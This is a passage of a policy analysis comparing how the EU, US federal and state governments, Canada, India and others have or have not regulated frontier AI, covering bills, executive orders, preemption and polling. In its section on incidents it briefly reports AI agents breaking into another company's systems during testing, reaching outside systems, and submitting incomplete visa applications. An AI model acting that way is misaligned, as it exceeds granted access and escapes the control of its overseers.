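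Canada tried to pass an AI law and failed for reasons that had little to do with investment. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill that also covered privacy. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament suspended, which ended all unfinished bills. The investment argument better explains why the next government did not revive it. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said the country should put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. Canada hosts Cohere, a sizeable developer, but mostly imports frontier models. It now puts some of its effort into international oversight and has proposed a global Technology Stability Board for AI, according to Uuk.

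India's technology ministry openly decided against a new AI law. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 conclude that existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, can handle most risks for now, and they list innovation over restraint among their principles. India was attracting very large investments at the time, including a $15 billion data centre project that Google had announced in Andhra Pradesh the month before. This fits the argument that governments hoping for investment avoid rules. But the guidelines leave room for a law if new risks appear, and India's abrupt withdrawal of its permission requirement in 2024 may have made officials wary of trying again.

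### Whether rules have moved companies or delayed products

Companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later, he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. It has since opened several offices there, and Anthropic has expanded in Europe too.

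There is much better evidence that companies delay products in Europe, but the best-known cases either involved other laws or had no clear legal cause.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its launch in 180 countries | Data protection law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
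| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Licence excluded EU users from September 2024 | Data protection law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, over two months after the US | Unclear; the UK and Switzerland also had to wait |

All these delays began before the AI Act's model duties took effect in August 2025. There appears to be no documented case of a developer withholding a model from the EU to avoid notifying the Commission, though one could have gone undocumented because companies rarely explain why a product is late. Cornelißen adds that the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

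A study could separate the effect of the model rules from that of other laws by comparing how long models above and below 10^25 FLOP took to reach the EU after their American release, before and after August 2025. If the average delay rose from 10 days to 40 for models above the threshold and from 10 to 15 for those below it, the extra 25 days would be a reasonable estimate of the rules' effect. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for frontier AI.

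The nearest evidence comes from data protection. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to investment in US ones after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. This makes it plausible that regulation can reduce investment. But the GDPR affects almost every company that handles personal data, including small start-ups, whereas the frontier rules cover perhaps a dozen companies that could easily pay for compliance.

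European companies have also made claims about investment in their lobbying. In July 2025, more than 40 executives, including Mistral's, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years and warned that it threatened Europe's competitiveness. The Commission let the Act's rules for AI models take effect on time in August. In September, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The rules evidently did not deter Mistral's largest investor, though the company might have raised more without the Act.

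California provides little evidence of relocation either. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, but the reason he gave was a state law about schools and gender identity. The next month he publicly supported SB 1047.

### How well the argument predicts adoption

If the simplest version of the argument is right, governments that host a leading developer have no frontier rule and other governments have one. The table leaves out China, whose rule does not depend on compute, and compares this prediction with the situation in December 2026 for the other ten governments.

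| Government | Hosts a leading developer? | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | No rule | Rule |
| US federal | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| UK | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| EU | No | Rule | Rule |
| South Korea | No | Rule | Rule |
| New York | No | Rule | Rule |
| Illinois | No | Rule | Rule |
| Japan | No | Rule | No rule |
| Canada | No | Rule | No rule |
| India | No | Rule | No rule |

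The prediction is right for six of the ten governments, barely better than chance. It would also have been wrong about the US federal government in 2024, when the reporting rule was still in place. If South Korea were counted as a host because of its smaller developers, the prediction would be right for five.

Extending the argument to governments that only hope to host AI companies weakens it. All ten governments have that hope, so the argument would imply that none of them has a rule. Defenders could reply that some governments hope more strongly than others, but they would need to measure this without relying on whether a government had regulated.

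The EU only partly fits this argument. It has few frontier developers and imports most of its models, as the argument requires. But the resistance came from the member states with the most promising developers, and they lost on the main question, though they won concessions on the details. The resulting law is still the broadest of its kind. According to CSIS, it covers more models, risks and types of harm than any American state law.

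California is the clearest counterexample, and its size may explain why. A developer that left would lose the engineers, investors and suppliers around it, and would still have to comply with SB 53 if the law covered it elsewhere. Governments with a large market, like the EU, or a cluster of companies that is hard to leave, like California, may therefore worry less about losing companies. The UK, Canada and India have neither advantage to the same degree. But this does not explain why Japan has no rule when South Korea, with a smaller economy, does, or why Illinois, which has no cluster of AI developers, adopted the strictest of the three state laws.

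## Why the US federal government has no licensing or reporting law

The United States has more frontier developers than any other country, yet since January 2025 no federal law or regulation has required them to report their training, register, or get permission to release a model. Officials in Washington worry more that Chinese companies will overtake these developers than that the developers will move abroad, and the Trump administration has based its case against mandatory rules on the worry about China. Congress could have passed a law anyway, but its members disagree about how it should affect existing state laws.

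### The argument from the race with China

In July 2025, the administration published a plan to win what it called the "AI race", according to Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary. As an argument against licensing and reporting, the race has three premises:

1. The United States is in a race with China to build the most capable AI, and a great deal depends on who leads.
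2. Mandatory review slows the release of American models.
3. Slower releases cost the United States its lead.

Critics question whether the administration puts America's lead over China above everything else, because in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite records showing that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The chips would presumably help Chinese developers far more than a month's delay to an American model would. Defenders of the sales reply that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. That may be right, but it means accepting that a policy can be worthwhile even if it reduces the lead somewhat, as supporters of reporting also believe.

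Whether mandatory review slows releases depends on the type of rule. A licensing agency with too few specialists could keep a finished model waiting for months, and China's filing process takes about two months in Beijing. Reporting need not delay anything, and the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal gave officials no power to stop a training run. Opponents argue that reporting leads to licensing, because officials who receive worrying test results will want the power to act on them. This fear is reasonable, since the EU combines notification with a power to recall models. But Congress could require reporting without giving officials the power to act on the results.

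The claim that slower releases cost the lead is the hardest to assess. Suppose the government holds every new American model for d months, and that a fraction f of each delay carries over to the next model because the developer earns revenue and learns from users later. The nth model then comes out late by

delay = d × [1 + f × (n − 1)].

If each model is held for one month and none of the delay carries over to the next, the sixth model is one month late, just like the first. If half of each delay carries over, the sixth model is 3.5 months late, and if all of it carries over, the sixth is six months late. A developer can use a finished model internally while it waits, including to help build the next one, so a review before release probably causes little carry-over. The carry-over would be larger for a start-up that needs each release in order to raise money, and larger still if officials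 had to approve the training itself.

The argument is therefore fairly strong against licensing and weak against reporting. It also can't explain by itself why federal policy changed in January 2025, because the United States was already competing with China when Biden imposed the reporting duty in 2023. The change of party explains the timing better, since the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order six months before Trump revoked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which led many Americans to conclude that the US lead had shrunk, on the same day as the revocation.

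### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration came closest to reviewing models in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

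The administration was reportedly split. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had publicly favoured a safety check before release. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, reportedly raised concerns about the draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that other tech industry leaders also called the president. These accounts are second-hand, but they agree with Trump's explanation that he disliked parts of the draft.

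The May draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, compared with 30 in the order Trump signed on 2 June. BGR and Mitchell describe the signed order as scaled back, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the earlier draft "nearly identical" to it. Both descriptions could be fair if the main change was the length of the review.

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Because the test is secret, a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model is covered,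 as it could with a compute threshold, and has to ask the government. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to partners, although some summaries say they are counted from public release. For example, a developer that planned to share a model with selected banks and utilities on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September, and the public might not get the model until November.

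Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not mention reporting or registration, and it limits only section 3, so officials could still use other powers. Ten days later, they used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models.

The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. The White House also did not want to appear to have started regulating. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a social media post in which the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models.

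### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI. At the launch, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

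The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. They also promised to have internal teams check that these controls work and to use outside auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Trump called these commitments "self-policing".

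The accord goes further than the laws of California and New York by including outside audits, and it starts them sooner than Illinois will. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance. But no official can fine a company for missing these dates or choosing a lenient auditor.

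Less than a week after the signing, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter in mid-October. It has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due in February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force soon told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

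The task force is also considering whether to make such reports compulsory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton discussed this on 17 October and gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The report must also cover the consequences of excessive regulation.

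Clayton's interest in compulsory reports, 18 days after the companies signed a voluntary accord, suggests that the administration's objection to mandatory rules is less firm than its public statements imply. An incident-reporting requirement would fit its position fairly well, because companies would report only after something had gone wrong and would not have to delay releases. By early December, the administration had not imposed such a requirement. The next president could cancel one issued under the Defense Production Act as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, similarly criticized the task force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress.

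### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed nearly every kind of rule that this comparison covers.

| Bill | Main requirement | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP must take part in federal testing before release | Referred to a Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026) | Safety disclosure and audits; three-year freeze on state laws | Discussion draft |
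| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026) | Registration, safety disclosure, audits; emergency orders | Referred to two House committees; Trahan is revising it |
| SAFE AI Act (Warner, July 2026) | Federal process to test and verify models | Part of a published policy framework |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September 2026) | No release of superintelligence; pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both houses |
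| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Ability to shut systems down; shutdown orders after certain catastrophic incidents | Planned |

Most of the 2026 entries come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). None of these bills appears to have reached a floor vote in either chamber. Those formally introduced expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

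The Great American AI Act was the broadest proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan published the 269-page draft on 4 June. Besides setting rules for frontier developers, it covered education, research and the workforce. It would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The freeze was the concession to industry, but it reduced support for the draft elsewhere. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups also opposed it.

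In July, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill uses the 10^26 threshold of the state laws but defines a large developer mainly by its spending. A developer would qualify if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over that period would be a large developer under the bill, but the state laws would exempt it from most duties because its annual revenue is far below $500 million.

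Large developers would register with a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation with continuing access to their records. The government would license these organisations, but developers would not need a licence to train or release a model. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law.

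The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, so the government would find it harder to improvise as it did with export controls in June.

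The bill has stalled partly because of its timing. *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an entry on the legislative tracker LegiScan, shows that the sponsors introduced it on 23 July, just before the summer recess and an election campaign. Disagreement over state laws is a more serious obstacle. The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The word "new", read literally, might spare laws that states have already passed, but Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois.

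After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force, an approach called floor preemption. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

Under the July text, a company would accept federal duties and escape the corresponding state ones. If the federal law were only a floor, the company would also have to meet any stricter state duties. Supporters of strict rules worry that under the July text, states would give up existing laws for a federal law that an administration friendly to industry might not enforce.

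The Democrats' new majorities will be too small to settle this without Republicans. They will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they normally need to end debate on a bill. If Trump vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of each house to override him, including 11 Republican senators and, on the seats counted by the end of November, about 31 Republican representatives. A bill would therefore probably need Trump's support to become law.

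### Attempts to displace state laws

Some Republicans and technology companies have put more effort into removing state rules than into writing federal ones. Their first major attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House included in its budget bill in May 2025. The Senate version made the moratorium a condition for receiving certain broadband money, so that the provision would satisfy the rules for budget bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year compromise, then abandoned it and moved to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July 2025.

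Senators' support for state regulation of frontier AI was weaker than the margin suggests. Many of them worried about losing state laws that protect children or musicians, and no state yet had a frontier law in force. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to delete it after the compromise failed. A 2026 draft AI bill from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office also includes a preemption section.

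In December 2025, Trump tried to achieve some of the same results without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes his Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a $42 billion federal broadband programme. States can use these funds for purposes other than building networks. It is unclear whether any state has lost money as a result of the order.

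A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The Constitution lets federal law override state law, but this normally requires a statute or a regulation based on one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has raised this objection to each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission tried to answer the objection by proposing a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with existing federal law and are invalid to that extent. The group replied that the commission lacked the power to do this.

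The most visible result so far came in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement. The litigation probably contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislature had already postponed the original law after businesses complained. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws.

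Supporters of preemption mainly argue that complying with many different state laws is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About 94% of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about growth. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company that has to follow dozens of these laws can reasonably complain, but the argument is much weaker against the frontier laws, because there are only three, their main definitions match, and OpenAI wrote a single safety framework to fit all of them.

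### Effects on the states

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, argues that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The timing gives his argument some support, since no state had a frontier law while the federal reporting duty existed, and three states signed one in the 18 months after it ended. Newsom also wrote in his 2024 veto message that California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing.

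But states didn't need federal inaction to try passing their own laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, while the Commerce Department was still preparing its reporting regulation. Federal inaction also affects all 50 states equally, so it can't explain why only three adopted a law. At most, it helped legislators who already wanted a state law argue for one.

The threat of preemption had little effect on the states that did adopt laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's December order. The Illinois legislature passed its law the following May, and the governor signed it in July, a month after Obernolte and Trahan proposed freezing such laws.

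The best evidence that the threat deterred anyone comes from Utah. Fiefia's HB 286 would have applied above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it, and both accounts could be true if he saw that it could not pass.

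Utah suggests another explanation for why all three adopters had Democratic governors and legislatures. Republican legislators may be as worried about frontier AI as Democrats, but they have much more to lose by defying a Republican president. Fiefia's own voters did not punish him. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027. One bill is limited evidence, and HB 286 might have failed without the letter. But if it passed after the White House dropped its opposition, that would be good evidence that federal pressure had been holding Republican states back. Democrats also gained full control of six more states in the November elections. If several of those states passed frontier laws in 2027, party control would look more important than large populations.

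Some Republicans in other states have also resisted Washington. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June against the proposed three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

### State clauses that accept federal standards

California, New York and Illinois prepared for a federal law by including clauses that let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of some state requirements. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains the procedure. A state agency first decides that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is about as strict as the state's own rule, or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard. Complying with that standard satisfies the state's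 requirement, and failing to comply with it breaks state law.

The clauses in California's and New York's laws cover only incident reports. Illinois also allows developers to use federal standards for their safety frameworks and audits. None of the three states has to accept a weak federal rule. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days, California could accept the federal rule because its own deadline is 15 days, but New York could refuse because its deadline is 72 hours. If New York refused, developers would have to meet both the federal deadline and New York's.

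These clauses reduce duplication, which weakens the industry's main complaint about a patchwork of laws. Morrison Foerster adds that they may make courts less likely to find that a future federal law displaces the state laws by implication. They could also give legal force to federal standards that have none of their own. If Clayton's task force published strict enough guidance on incident reports, a state could accept it without a vote in Congress, and a developer that chose to follow the guidance would then be bound by it under state law.

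Under the state clauses, a state agency judges whether the federal rule is strict enough. Trahan's federal floor would probably leave courts to judge whether a state law is stricter than the federal one, and companies could spend years arguing that it isn't.

### Company support for a federal law

OpenAI's position on federal rules has changed more than once. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In March 2025, the company asked the White House for a voluntary federal partnership and relief from state AI laws. Two months later, Altman warned senators against requiring government approval before a model's release. Reuters reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety rules.

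Anthropic has been more consistent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025 and called for a federal transparency standard instead. The trade associations have changed least. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in December 2026 that the industry wanted a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". His group was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the FRONTIER Act.

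Congress has not yet acted on OpenAI's request, partly because the company made it when members had only a few working weeks left before the election. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI signed the White House accord, which gave opponents of a statute a voluntary alternative that the company had accepted. OpenAI's president had meanwhile helped to fund Leading the Future, which backs candidates who favour light regulation. A member of Congress could reasonably doubt how hard the company would work for a strict bill.

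A more basic obstacle is that companies and legislators who both support mandatory national rules can want different things from them. A federal law appeals to a company that already complies with three state laws largely because it would replace them and prevent a fourth. Many Democrats, however, want federal duties in addition to the state laws. Trahan's revised bill would impose federal duties without removing stricter state ones, so OpenAI's response to it will be better evidence of what the company wants than its general call for regulation.

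## Incidents, public opinion and copying between governments

The dates and the polls give less support than one might expect to a simple account of how frontier AI rules come about: something goes visibly wrong, voters become alarmed, and politicians respond, often by borrowing a law that another government has already written. Each part of this account is plausible, and the sequence of events at OpenAI suggests it. The company asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026, two months after its own agents had broken into another company's systems.

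### Whether incidents lead to rules

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis can open a short "policy window" in which a law may pass if someone has a proposal ready and the politicians in power are willing. In 1937, for example, a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in the United States, and the next year Congress passed a drug safety bill that had been stuck for about five years.

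If frontier AI works the same way, governments should adopt rules soon after serious incidents.

| Date | Events involving AI models | Acts of governments |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2025 | | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act; California enacts SB 53; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | |
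| May 2026 | | Illinois's legislature passes SB 315 |
| June 2026 | | Trump signs an order on voluntary testing |
| 6 July 2026 | | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| Mid-July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test | |
| 23 July 2026 | | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| Late July to September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more cases of agents reaching outside systems | |
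| September 2026 | | New York announces its registration timetable; companies sign the White House accord |
| October 2026 | | The European Commission questions both companies; US officials discuss compulsory incident reports |

The EU, South Korea and all three states adopted their laws before the July breach, though Illinois's governor signed SB 315 only days before it. The breach therefore can't explain any of the five compute-threshold laws in this comparison.

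Mythos could have helped only the Illinois law. The legislature voted a month after Anthropic restricted the model, and the House vote was unanimous. But the bill might have passed easily without Mythos, because most of it came from California's law of the previous September and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The public also learned of the danger from Anthropic's announcement rather than from a disaster caused by the model, so Mythos wasn't a failure in the usual sense.

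The argument is stronger if it covers impressive new abilities as well as failures. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 preceded China's measures on generative AI, Biden's order and the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. But politicians in London, Tokyo and Delhi saw ChatGPT too, so its release can explain why several governments acted in 2023, but not why others didn't.

Officials have tied a few later measures to particular incidents. Jay Clayton, who leads the federal task force, pointed to Anthropic's visa-application incident when he discussed making incident reports compulsory. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes, but it was enforcing an existing law. The June order followed Mythos and set up a voluntary test of the ability that had raised concerns about the model.

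New York is harder to classify. On 21 September, Governor Hochul announced that developers would begin registering in November. Infobae reports that the state is also studying "kill switches" to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the state dropped that idea in 2025. Its return after a summer of escaped agents suggests that those incidents may have influenced New York. But Hochul and the state's attorney general justified the law by the lack of federal rules, and mentioned dangers such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in general terms.

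By early December, no government without a frontier rule had adopted one in response to the breach. This is only mild evidence against an effect, because so little time had passed. Three states enacted frontier laws in the 21 months between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing in Illinois, or about 0.14 a month. If laws arrived at random at that pace, five months would bring 0.7 new laws on average, and the chance of seeing none would be

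e^(−0.7) ≈ 50%.

Even if the breach had doubled the pace, the chance of none would still be about 25% (e^(−1.4)). Most state legislatures had also finished their sessions for the year by July. The sessions that begin in January 2027 will be a much better test. If Kingdon is right, states that already have a bill, such as Michigan and Massachusetts, should act before states that would have to write one.

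Reporting laws can also increase the number of known incidents, because a government that requires incident reports will learn of more of them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A study that found more known incidents in places with such laws therefore could not conclude that the incidents had caused the laws.

### A simulated bill after a simulated attack

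Researchers can ask a language model what would have happened if there had been an AI disaster in 2024. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for simulating AI policy. An appendix describes an earlier pilot system that estimated whether a government would adopt a given rule under different conditions.

In the pilot, a language model played several stakeholders: a politician, a voter, an AI company, a national security agency and a research lab. Each had a main incentive, such as re-election for the politician and profit for the company. The researchers write a stakeholder's overall interest, U, as a weighted sum:

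U = α(re-election) + β(party) + γ(economy) + δ(national security) + ε(safety)

The Greek letters are weights, and the weight on AI safety is usually not the largest. For each proposed rule, the model assigned each stakeholder a position between −2 and +2 and a score for how much they cared about AI at the time. It then simulated the government's decision, counting stakeholders more heavily if they had more electoral power, and produced a probability of adoption.

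In normal conditions, the model gave a licensing requirement for frontier training an 8% chance of adoption and a compute-reporting rule 18%. After an attack on the power grid, it gave both 82%. Another scenario placed a vetoed frontier AI bill, apparently SB 1047, one week after a catastrophic AI attack. The model gave that bill an 82% chance, compared with 35% for a neutral description of what seems to be the same bill without the attack.

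These results are weak evidence that incidents cause adoption. The model's answer depends on a prompt that describes the attack and on training text that presumably includes many accounts of disasters followed by new laws. It may therefore only reflect what people who write about politics already believe, whereas a real government's decision after a real attack could prove those beliefs wrong. Le and colleagues call the figures scenario estimates rather than predictions, and they have since replaced the pilot with a newer system.

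The figures are also less precise than they look. The model gave exactly 82% to the two rules after the grid attack and to four of the real decisions that the researchers list, including a ban on AI voices in robocalls, so it seems to use 82% to mean "very likely". The researchers scored the pilot as right on 37 of 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, although some of the outcomes might have been in the model's training data. One miss was a light AI-promotion law without penalties, which the model gave a 7% chance. That description fits Japan's law.

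The newer benchmark compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it offers slightly better evidence. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on adopted measures and the accuracy on failed ones. A model given only the bill scored 0.80, and one also given a dated list of earlier events scored 0.89, which suggests that events help to predict whether a bill passes. But a simple rule based only on the bill's jurisdiction scored 0.86, so lasting differences between governments predict outcomes nearly as well.

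### Support for regulation in seven countries

Public opinion might explain adoption if people wanted AI regulation only in some places. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each. They asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

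| Country | Average support | Frontier rule by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Filing for public AI services, with no compute threshold |
| UK | 5.54 | None |
| US | 5.40 | None at federal level; laws in three states |
| Germany | 5.30 | EU AI Act |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Not among the eleven governments compared |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Not among the eleven governments compared |
| India | 4.77 | None |

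Average support is well above the midpoint of 4 in every country, so high support can't by itself explain why some governments have a rule and others don't. The small differences between countries also explain little. India has the lowest support and no rule, as one would expect, but support is higher in the UK, which has no rule, than in Germany, which is subject to the AI Act.

The survey also measured which kinds of regulation people prefer. Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals and picked one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because the researchers assigned these features at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

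People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. In the remaining 57%, the gap must have been about

12 / 0.57 ≈ 21 points,

or roughly 61% to 39%. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US. It was modest in India, and in China it was too small to be statistically significant. The preference for government over company rules was much weaker overall, and Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms write the rules.

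About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were similar among those who passed. A bigger limitation is that the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Someone who wants safety rules for police software may have no opinion on whether a developer should report a training run.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy, which emphasizes innovation and the market, does not match what Americans want. They expect policies that ignore public preferences to meet more resistance. They may be right, but federal politicians have so far been able to leave the demand for regulation unmet.

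### What salience might explain

One possible reason is that most voters who want regulation don't choose candidates based on it. Political scientists call the importance that people attach to an issue its salience. Politicians have little reason to act on a popular rule with low salience, especially if its few opponents care a great deal.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Even with that majority, a legislator could lose votes by backing a rule if opponents cared more about the issue than supporters did. In a district of 100,000 voters with the same split, if 1% of those who want more regulation and 10% of those who want less would switch their vote over the issue, the legislator would gain 660 votes and lose 1,200. If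 3% of supporters would switch, the gain would be 1,980 votes and would exceed the loss, although overall support would still be 66%.

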